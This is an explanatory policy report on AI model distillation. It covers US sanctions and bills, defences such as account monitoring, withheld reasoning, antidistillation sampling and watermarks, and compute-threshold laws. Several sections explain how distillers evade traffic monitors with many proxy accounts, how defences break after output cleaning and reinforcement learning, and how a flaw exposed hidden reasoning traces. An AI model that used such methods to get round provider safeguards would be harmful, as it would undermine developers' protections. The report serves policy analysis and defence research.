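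Trade secret law fits the companies' loss more closely. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It is hard to call an answer secret when any customer can buy it, though hidden reasoning traces might qualify. American law permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, and distillation resembles that. But the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of false accounts may matter more than the training itself.

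Whether distillation counts as trade secret theft affects sanctions as well as lawsuits. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The government first used it on February 24, 2026. Wildeford and Bearman recommend applying it to distillation and the proxy services that support it, but acknowledge that treating the sum of a model's answers as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

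### Sanctions and bills by the end of November 2026

Despite the strong language, the government had punished very little by the autumn. Its main tool would be the Commerce Department's Entity List, because American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company and seldom get one. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The stated concern was DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence services, not distillation. By mid-October the government had still listed no company for distilling models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

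The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would force the administration to set out its evidence. A House committee approved the bill on April 22, a week after its introduction. The administration would have 180 days after the bill became law to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models, who had supplied the false accounts, and whether governments had helped. It would publish a list of the companies. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets.

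Just Security considers that discretion useful because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped. It also values the required assessment of how much each company relied on distillation, which would fill the largest gap in the public evidence. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud providers, and sanctions could cause trouble for American firms with products built on Chinese open models. The bill had not become law by November 15, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

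A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, gave Johnson his impression that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the cost.

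None of these measures would undo distillation that has already happened. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each generation of models that Chinese developers distill gives all of them lasting gains, and open weights make this more likely. If one company trains on Claude's answers and publishes the resulting model's weights, others can build on that model without contacting Anthropic, and sanctions on the first company would not apply to them.

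The government's firmest action was a Commerce Department chip rule that took effect on November 19. It requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Distillation spares a company some of the work of finding good answers, but the company still has to train the student model. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power entirely.

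## 2024 to 2026: preventing distillation and detecting it afterwards

A company that sells access to a model has to give customers the model's answers, which they can save. The company can still choose its customers, monitor their use, withhold part of the model's output, or alter the text to make it poor training data. All of these measures also affect honest customers, because a correct answer with clear working helps a person for much the same reasons it helps a student model.

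### Choosing customers and watching traffic

The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its account verification. According to AI News, stricter checks are most needed for access through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. These checks therefore burden students, researchers and small firms, few of whom want to copy Claude. Identity checks make it harder for one person to open thousands of accounts, but they are less effective against the proxy services that distillers allegedly used.

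Companies therefore monitor traffic as well. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for requests typical of distillation, and compares accounts' behaviour to find those acting together. Diao and colleagues describe PRADA (2019), an early detection method that raises an alarm when the statistical pattern of a series of queries differs from an ordinary user's. They point out that someone with hundreds of accounts can make each one look ordinary, as in Alibaba's alleged campaign. A usage limit low enough to stop such accounts would also stop many programmers.

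Even an accurate monitor will flag many honest users if distillers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distiller runs 1,000 of a company's million accounts, and that the monitor flags 90 percent of the distiller's accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 900 of the distiller's accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so about 11 out of 12 flagged accounts belong to innocent customers. The company can ban every flagged account and lose customers, or have staff investigate each one while the distiller keeps collecting answers.

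The public record suggests that monitoring finds campaigns more reliably than it prevents them. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) puts the figure at over 23 million by September. At least 19 million exchanges therefore either took place after Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot or were missed in its first count. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it disrupted every operation described there and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) infers from such reports that companies can so far recognise a coordinated campaign only in hindsight. It describes real-time detection across many accounts as one of the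 most important unsolved problems.

### What companies withhold

Until about 2024, many companies returned the model's probabilities along with its text. That year, researchers used carefully chosen queries to recover part of the weights of a commercial language model, and many companies have since restricted access to these probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes. For example, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the start of an answer and have its newer models continue it. Developers who used these features for ordinary purposes, such as measuring a model's confidence or fixing the format of its replies, have lost them too.

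The reasoning trace is the most valuable thing to withhold, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give customers summaries of it instead. Users still get the final answer, but they have less information for checking how the model reached it. Apart from any effect on distillation, summaries make the model less likely to reveal passwords or access keys it has memorised.

A company can also have its model refuse a whole subject. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity reportedly defeated a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's cyber skills by distillation. They consider the trade-off sensible in such a dangerous field, though the model also refuses requests from security researchers. A company could hardly do the same for programming in general, since many of its customers pay for help with programming.

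Hiding a reasoning trace also depends on ordinary software security. In 2026 researchers found a flaw in how some companies returned encrypted reasoning that let them recover the hidden traces. Google had fixed it for Gemini by the time Javaheri and colleagues ran their experiments. The exploit stops working once a company fixes the flaw, but traces collected before then remain usable as training data.

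### Nine defences tested on one student

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several ways of withholding or altering a teacher model's answers. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied one defence at a time to these answers and trained a fresh copy of the student, an older Qwen model with 7 billion weights, on each result.

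For each defence, he calculated how much of the student's score survived and how much worse the teacher's own answers became for customers:

student's share = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

cost to users = 1 − teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it

A good defence makes both numbers small. These are the results for the strongest version of each:

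| What the company does to the answers | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Conversation (out of 10) | Average cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0 |
| Rewords them as freely as possible | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| Replaces 30% with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
| Cuts them off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 5% |
| Removes the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |

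Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The programming test has 164 problems, so 93.9 percent is four more correct solutions than 91.5 percent. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, cutting the student's mathematics score by more than half. It had no such effect on the programming score, perhaps because a finished program already contains the steps of its solution.

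Wrong answers lowered the teacher's own mathematics score by almost a quarter but did surprisingly little damage to the student. OpenThoughts had similarly found that discarding wrong answers made no significant difference. A company that poisons its answers this way may harm its customers more than its imitators.

When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's outputs, the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. He attributes the drop to the loss of the reasoning, but he removed it after the teacher had finished, which should leave a correct final answer correct. The removal may have damaged many of the answers as well. If so, the result overstates both the protection against distillation and the loss of accuracy for users that would come from a product that hides the reasoning and returns the answer intact.

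Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from the same family, and acknowledges that students from other families may be harder to train on a given teacher's answers. He also assumed a naive copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Defences that failed against this copier should also fail against a more capable one.

### What counts as breaking a defence

Rewording an answer at random leaves its lesson intact, so other researchers have tried to choose the words that would teach a student least. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling. As the teacher writes, the company uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much each possible next token would worsen a student trained on it. It then shifts the teacher's probabilities towards the harmful tokens:

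p′(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/τ) · exp(λ · Δ(y))

Here p(y) is the teacher's usual probability for token y, τ is the temperature, Δ(y) is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, with Δ equal to 0 for the more likely token and 1 for the other. With λ = 0.5, the less likely token's probability rises from 40 to 52 percent. A reader may not notice one such change, but a long answer can contain many, and some will be mistakes.

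In the original evaluation, one setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percent and the student's by about 40 percent. That loss of teacher accuracy is already a serious drawback for a company whose customers can switch to a competitor.

Libon and colleagues repeated this evaluation with the same models and 5,231 school mathematics problems. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the student 3 billion. The researchers kept the same defence but dropped the original assumption that the copier would train on the answers exactly as they arrived. They cleaned up the collected answers first, which required no further queries and no knowledge of the defence. The student's accuracy then rose significantly at every strength of the defence that left the teacher reasonably useful.

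They therefore argue that "this defence works" is meaningless without a description of the copier it works against. That description should include how many queries the copier can send, how many different questions it has, and what the service lets a customer control and see. Queries can outnumber questions because a copier can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer. Good new questions may also cost more than extra queries.

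The point matters in practice because companies already alter some outputs. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic sometimes secretly added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. If a regulator or court accepts such a measure as adequate because it passed a weak test, the company may have less reason to look for better protection.

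### Protection that fades with further training

Javaheri and colleagues also object that every earlier test they know of measured the student as soon as it had finished training on the teacher's answers. A serious developer would then train it further with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1.

In one experiment, students with half a billion weights were trained on answers from a teacher with 1.5 billion, protected by antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The weakest setting lowered the teacher's score by 10 percent, the middle one by 30 percent and the strongest by 86 percent. All three hurt the students at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings scored almost the same as one trained on unprotected answers, and better than one that had received only reinforcement learning. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but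 it also lowered the teacher's score too much for the teacher to be useful.

A rough calculation shows how the gap can close. If a student makes 16 attempts at each question, as in R1's training, it needs at least one success to learn from that question. Suppose that, after distillation, a student trained on unprotected answers solves a hard problem in 15 percent of attempts, and one trained on protected answers in 10 percent. Their chances of at least one success in 16 attempts are then 93 and 81 percent. The defence made the second student a third less accurate, but that student can still learn from most of the same problems.

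Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern with summarised reasoning. They trained students with 3 billion weights on material derived from the summaries and answers that customers receive from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full hidden traces of the Claude and GPT models. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison. They informed all three companies, which approved publication.

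If this holds for larger models, summaries protect a company's reasoning much less than Jiang's result for removed reasoning suggests. A summary shows the user which steps mattered, which is most of what a student needs before it starts practising by itself. To remove this information, the company would have to give honest users a worse explanation.

The evidence is still narrow. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematical tasks, and they could not afford to run reinforcement learning on student models with more than 3 billion weights, about a thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. They expect agents that write software to have the same weakness, because the agents' summaries and intermediate answers also reveal information. But they did not test this, and what a summary leaves out may be much harder to recover in longer tasks.

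Diao and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't make any individual answer worse. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question in different ways. A starting number called a seed determines these random choices. Their method uses one seed for every account's first question on a given subject, another for every account's second, and so on. A person with one account gets answers as varied as before, but a distiller who asks the same question from 50 accounts may get 50 copies of one answer.

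When K accounts each send T queries, the expected gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, the extra accounts add nothing, so the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T and is about seven times as large with 50 accounts. The benefit is smaller in practice because different questions still produce different answers, and a broad skill offers many questions to ask. In the tests with the most realistic teacher, which had 397 billion weights, the method reduced the mathematics and programming scores of students with 7 or 8 billion weights. It is unclear how much of this reduction would remain after reinforcement learning.

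### Watermarks that persist in a student

If prevention fails, the owner of the teacher may still want to prove what happened. One way is to put a watermark in the teacher's text, meaning a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. In a common design, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token, in a way that depends on the preceding text. The model then slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how many of n tokens came from the favoured half. If the count is g, the test statistic is:

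z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

In unmarked text, about half the tokens come from the favoured half by chance, and z stays close to zero.

A student that trains on watermarked text learns some of the pattern. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sander and colleagues, who called watermarks "radioactive" because traces remain in the student even when only a small part of its training data carries the mark. The trace can be faint. If a student uses favoured tokens 51 percent of the time, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a z of only 0.6, which chance would equal or exceed about a quarter of the time. A sample of 62,500 tokens gives a z of 5, which an unmarked model would reach by chance only about once in 3.5 million tests. The investigator can therefore lower the rate of false alarms by collecting more text from the suspected model.

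That error rate assumes that each token in unmarked text matches the watermark by chance, independently of the others. If a model repeats the same phrase a hundred times, the test counts one coincidence a hundred times, so the investigator has to remove repetition first. The rate of missed cases is harder to state because it depends on how much marked text the student was trained on and what happened to that text before training. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rewords it, so a negative result is weak evidence that the student wasn't trained on marked text.

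Even a very strong positive result proves only that marked text, or text derived from it, was in the training data. The developer may have collected that text from public web pages, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's. A company could make the evidence more specific by marking the output of accounts it already suspects with a separate key. That key's pattern would seldom appear on the open web, so finding it in a rival's model would point to those accounts.

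Only the company has the key, though, so outsiders would have to trust its test or have an independent examiner repeat it. Most watermarks also change the teacher's choice of words slightly, which makes the output a little worse for every customer. A forum post, *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, presents evidence for a hidden signature that leaves the teacher's abilities unchanged and may pass to students trained on either the teacher's probabilities or its text.

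### Comparing two finished models

Without a watermark, an investigator can test whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be. Comparing weights is a strong test of whether one model was fine-tuned from another, and it can expose a company that downloads an open model and presents it as its own. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only a little, so a derivative of Llama usually still has weights close to Llama's, whereas two models that start from different random weights don't resemble each other in this way. Comparing weights does not detect distillation, because a student model's weights come from its own base model and training, even if every answer it trained on came from Claude.

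To detect distillation, an investigator has to compare the models' outputs. Correct answers are little help, since any two good models will agree on them. Shared unusual mistakes are more revealing, but unrelated models also make many of the same errors because they trained on similar web pages.

Suppose two models both get the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong and choose the same wrong option on 62 percent of them, while unrelated models agree on 50 percent on average. If agreement on each question were an independent coin toss, the expected variation would be 1.6 percentage points, and 62 percent would be more than seven times that far from the average. The evidence is weaker if agreement between unrelated pairs itself varies by 4 points, because some pairs share more training data than others. The distance from the average is then only three times the normal variation.

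The error rate therefore depends on the comparison group. If an investigator has 20 pairs of models known to be unrelated, and the suspected pair agrees more than any of them, the chance of a false alarm is still about 1 in 21, unless the investigator makes assumptions about how extreme other pairs could be. Few frontier models are available for comparison, and it is difficult to find recent ones that were certainly never trained on each other's text. As AI-written text accumulates on the web, even models that weren't distilled from each other become more alike.

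Similar outputs also don't show which model learned from the other, or whether either did. If Kimi K3 and Claude share unusual habits, Moonshot may have trained on Claude's answers, or both models may have learned from the same third source. Release dates can rule out some explanations, as they did for several of the teacher models in the September advisory. Comparing outputs can still help an investigator choose which model to examine more closely, but it shouldn't decide a lawsuit or a sanction by itself.

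### When a model gives another company's name

*How To Catch a Distilled Model* opens with a Reddit joke about an expensive new model that "introduces itself as 'Claude from Anthropic' on day one". A language model can't check who built it. It answers that question from patterns in its training data, as it does any other question, though people often treat the answer as proof that it was distilled from another model.

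A student model trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant called itself Claude may repeat the name. But a base model trained on web pages full of ChatGPT conversations may also call itself ChatGPT, even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models. The name therefore shows at most that the model was trained on text in which an assistant used it.

Suppose that 30 percent of distilled models would give the teacher's name in a certain test, compared with 10 percent of models trained only on public text. If a suspect model gives that name, an investigator who previously thought distillation as likely as not should become 75 percent confident, which justifies further investigation but little else. The real error rates are hard to establish because they depend on the prompt and a developer can teach a model its own name with a few examples. The absence of a wrong name is therefore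 almost no evidence against distillation. A wrong name is stronger evidence if it belongs to a model so new that little had been written about it when the suspect's developer collected training data from the web.

### The late arrival of GLM-5.5

A rival falling behind schedule would be a more direct sign that defences work. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an example. It missed its November release, which one anonymous source blamed partly on better safeguards. Z.ai had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the same source told Reuters that new American restrictions on computing could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times.

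Another person told Reuters that safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work as well. According to Constantin, Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy and Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. If so, part of the safeguards' effect was to shift Moonshot's distillation to other companies' models. Safeguards at two companies protect a skill from being copied only if the other available models are noticeably worse at it.

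The American rule instead restricts access to computing power. Chinese developers had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip exports. Since November 19, a supplier has needed a licence to send covered chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

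Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" and applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, so its terms could still change.

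KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. At $2 per chip-hour, the $5.6 million training run for DeepSeek-V3 comes to 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as an H100, which would take 750 chips about five months. The $294,000 of further training that produced R1 would take them eight days. Fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning traces, as in s1, would take less than a minute if the work divided perfectly among the chips.

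A developer could therefore stay below the limit and still distill a great deal. The rule mainly restricts training large new base models and running reinforcement learning at the scale leading developers now use. It makes it harder to get the full benefit of a rival's answers, because a student model's results depend heavily on its base model.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad for training. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that foreign Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less dependent on foreign computing power because it has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips.

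All the claims about schedules come from anonymous insiders, as KIberblick notes. Some of them may have reasons to exaggerate the effect of American measures, whether to excuse a late product or to argue for or against the policy. GLM-5.5 was due in November, the month the chip rule took effect, and existing services had three more months to obtain licences, so the rule can explain little of why the model missed that date. Better safeguards could explain it, but so could the model's size. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as the model underlying GLM-5.4, and projects of that size often run late.

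The forecast that Moonshot's release interval could double is also conditional on the company losing all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If each new Kimi model arrives four months behind the best closed models, close to the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured, moving from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average lag of Moonshot's best model from seven months to ten. Its maximum lag, just before a replacement, would rise from ten months to sixteen. Both lags would grow further if each new model also arrived further behind. While waiting for K4, users could still run Kimi K3, and another developer could release a better open model first.

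## What spreading capabilities mean for limits on AI models

The American chip rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use abroad. Other laws require safety measures for models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

Training operations are convenient to regulate because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can test what the model will do. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also spares small firms and universities, since reaching it costs more than $100 million at $2 per chip-hour. But the threshold makes sense only if models trained with fewer operations are also less capable. Distillation weakens that link, because a student model gets part of its skill from a teacher whose training is not in the student's total.

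### Counting a student's operations

Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. With P weights and D tokens, the total is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for large models that use all their weights on every token.

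In a hypothetical example, developers fine-tune a student with 32 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's Qwen-based student, on 800,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, going through the set twice. The student's base model learned from 18 trillion tokens, and the teacher has 671 billion weights, as many as R1. Writing a trace takes only two operations per teacher weight per token, since the teacher's weights stay the same.

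| Step | Calculation | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 6 × 32 billion × 16 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 0.003% |
| Writing the traces | 2 × 671 billion × 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Writing ten times as many and keeping a tenth | 10 × the line above | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pretraining the base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5% |

These assumptions overstate the compute, since DeepSeek's actual dataset had about half as many tokens and R1 uses only some of its weights for each token. Even with these assumptions, the whole project stays below 4 percent of the threshold, and the fine-tuning that passes on the teacher's skill takes about a thousandth as many operations as the pretraining.

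The Commission's guidelines include an example with H100 chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed in practice. At that rate, eight chips could fine-tune the student in nine days but would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would remedy this, but it would also cover weak models. If the teacher took 10²⁶ operations to train, every student would exceed the threshold. A tiny model that a hobbyist fine-tuned on a thousand of the teacher's answers would legally count as a frontier model. So might almost any model pretrained on recent web pages, because those pages contain text from leading models.

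Leaving the teacher out, however, would let a company train a very large model for internal use and sell a student that falls below the threshold but has much of the same skill.

### Distilled models in New York, California and Europe

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models without counting the computing used to train the teacher model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also counted as a frontier model any model distilled from one, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

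The $5 million minimum would have excluded the hobbyist, and probably the 32-billion-weight student too. At $2 per chip-hour, fine-tuning that student costs about $3,500. Including the pretraining of its base model brings the total to $3.9 million, which would exceed the minimum only if chips cost more than about $2.57 an hour. The act also counted only the "final training run", so someone who downloaded a finished base model could have argued that its pretraining did not count.

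Other parts of the definition were narrow too. The teacher's own training had to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so a student of a student was exempt. Students of DeepSeek's R1 were also exempt, because R1's base model took only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations by the same arithmetic. The definition limited distillation to "supervised learning" that gave a smaller model abilities similar to a larger one's. That wording fits training on traces, but it fits poorly with reinforcement learning in which the teacher grades the student's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do.

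The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A firm that distilled such models for $6 million each would not have been covered until its 17th.

These provisions will not take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million test. They left a plain threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

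Lawmakers took this definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, that law also adds up the computing for the first training run and all later modifications. Including fine-tuning does little to address distillation, because it adds only 3.1 × 10²¹ operations to the student model's total.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

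The European Commission's guidelines address distillation most directly. A developer has to count the operations used to generate synthetic training text, including text it discarded. It does not have to count the teacher model's training, or the generation of text that anyone can download, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Once a project such as OpenThoughts publishes its reasoning traces, the next developer can use them without counting the operations used to generate them.

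| Rule | Threshold | Counts writing the traces | Counts training the teacher | Covers the 32-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as passed in 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | Not mentioned | No | Probably not |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| California | 10²⁶ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| European Union | 10²⁵, or designation | Yes, unless public | No | Only by designation |

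The European rules also make it unlikely that whoever distills a model will be responsible for the result. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this student model, that threshold is over 10²⁴ operations, about 375 times what the fine-tuning takes.

### When leading models fall below the line

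Even without distillation, a fixed threshold covers less over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as the result of two conversions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

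By some estimates, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and the number of operations needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition has halved every nine months. Together these trends cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. After three years, a result that once cost $100 million would cost about $2.2 million, and one that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 6 × 10²⁴. Language models may not improve at the same rate, but the calculation shows how quickly the computation needed for a dangerous skill could fall below a threshold that once covered it.

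The leading developers advance too, since a company that still spends $100 million after those three years gets a model that would have cost $4.5 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that overseeing them can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. The lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further investment gains little and smaller developers catch up. Some harmful tasks probably have a ceiling too, because a model that can already guide someone through an attack doesn't need to get better at it.

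A threshold can therefore still work if it covers the leaders, but in December 2026 it became doubtful that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took at most 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Anthropic later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread.

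Most of those models are not frontier models under the California and New York definitions, though Anthropic may still have duties for its largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on the post, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that better methods since then would let a developer match it with a third as many. If he is right, a new model that matched Fable 5 would barely exceed the threshold, and the next improvement in methods would bring such a model below it.

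Regulators can lower the threshold, and the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its own when technology makes that necessary. But each cut brings more developers under the law. A law that counted only operations would need a threshold below 3.5 × 10²⁴ to cover the 32-billion-weight student, and that threshold would also cover DeepSeek-V3 and probably many models that pose no unusual danger.

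Kaplan was responding to a different proposal, by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and go past each limit only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations does not. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also would not reflect distillation during fine-tuning. For example, DeepSeek's Qwen-based student learned from R1 after pretraining, so its pretraining loss was the same as its base model's.

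### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to any model that can perform a stated task, however it learned to do so. Some developers name such capabilities in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. An evaluator might test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing how many succeed.

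New York's amended law partly adopts this approach. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. But the requirement covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so no one has to check a distilled model's capabilities unless it exceeds that compute threshold.

Tests of this kind can catch a student model that a count of operations would miss, but they are slow, and a developer can run them only on a model that already exists. A model that fails to show a skill may still have it if the tester prompted it badly. There are also too many models to test thoroughly, and most people who fine-tune a downloaded model would never contact a regulator.

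Regulators could first give short, cheap standard exams to every widely used model, then run the expensive trials only on those that score close to the leaders. The Commission's power to designate models allows something similar, because a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a capable model that was trained with little compute.

A government can use a test to decide which models to restrict, but the result does not in itself stop a capability from spreading. If a developer cannot publish the weights of a model that fails, the capability cannot spread through publication of those weights. Others could still distill the model by training their own models on its answers, unless the developer also has to restrict who can buy those answers.

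Testing also works only where governments require it. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, Dario Amodei wrote that mandatory tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to some because it also has an interest in preventing biological weapons.

### Limits on chips, releases and published methods

Governments can instead restrict something that a capability needs in order to spread. Each restriction affects the three routes differently:

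| Limit | Training on a model's answers | Copying its weights | Rebuilding it from published methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Little effect on fine-tuning | Makes the largest models hard to run | Slows it considerably for large models |
| No release of weights | Stops only methods that need the teacher's weights | Closes it, except for theft and earlier releases | No effect |
| No publication of methods | No effect | No effect | Slows it |

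Like the November rule, chip limits mainly hold back developers of large base models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay that supports stricter limits, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It answers the argument that clever methods can replace chips by noting that researchers need chips to run the many experiments that lead to those methods. This is a good reason to expect a shortage to slow Chinese progress, though Kaplan's disclosure suggests that companies with enough chips for experiments can train strong models with fewer operations than outsiders had assumed.

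Small groups are much harder to stop with export controls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls these controls useless for preventing people from stacking eight chips in a basement. That many chips could fine-tune the student model in nine days. Watching the leading laboratories would not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalent chips at the end of 2025. A thousand such chips could pretrain the student's base model in less than three months.

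A ban on releasing weights would close the recipient's easiest route, but it would not stop customers from distilling a closed model's answers, and a national ban would not bind developers abroad. New York has moved away from such limits. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have covered published weights. According to Cooley, the amendments removed that prohibition.

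Companies already limit what they publish about their methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) evaluated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. As a result, readers have to take more of METR's conclusions on trust.

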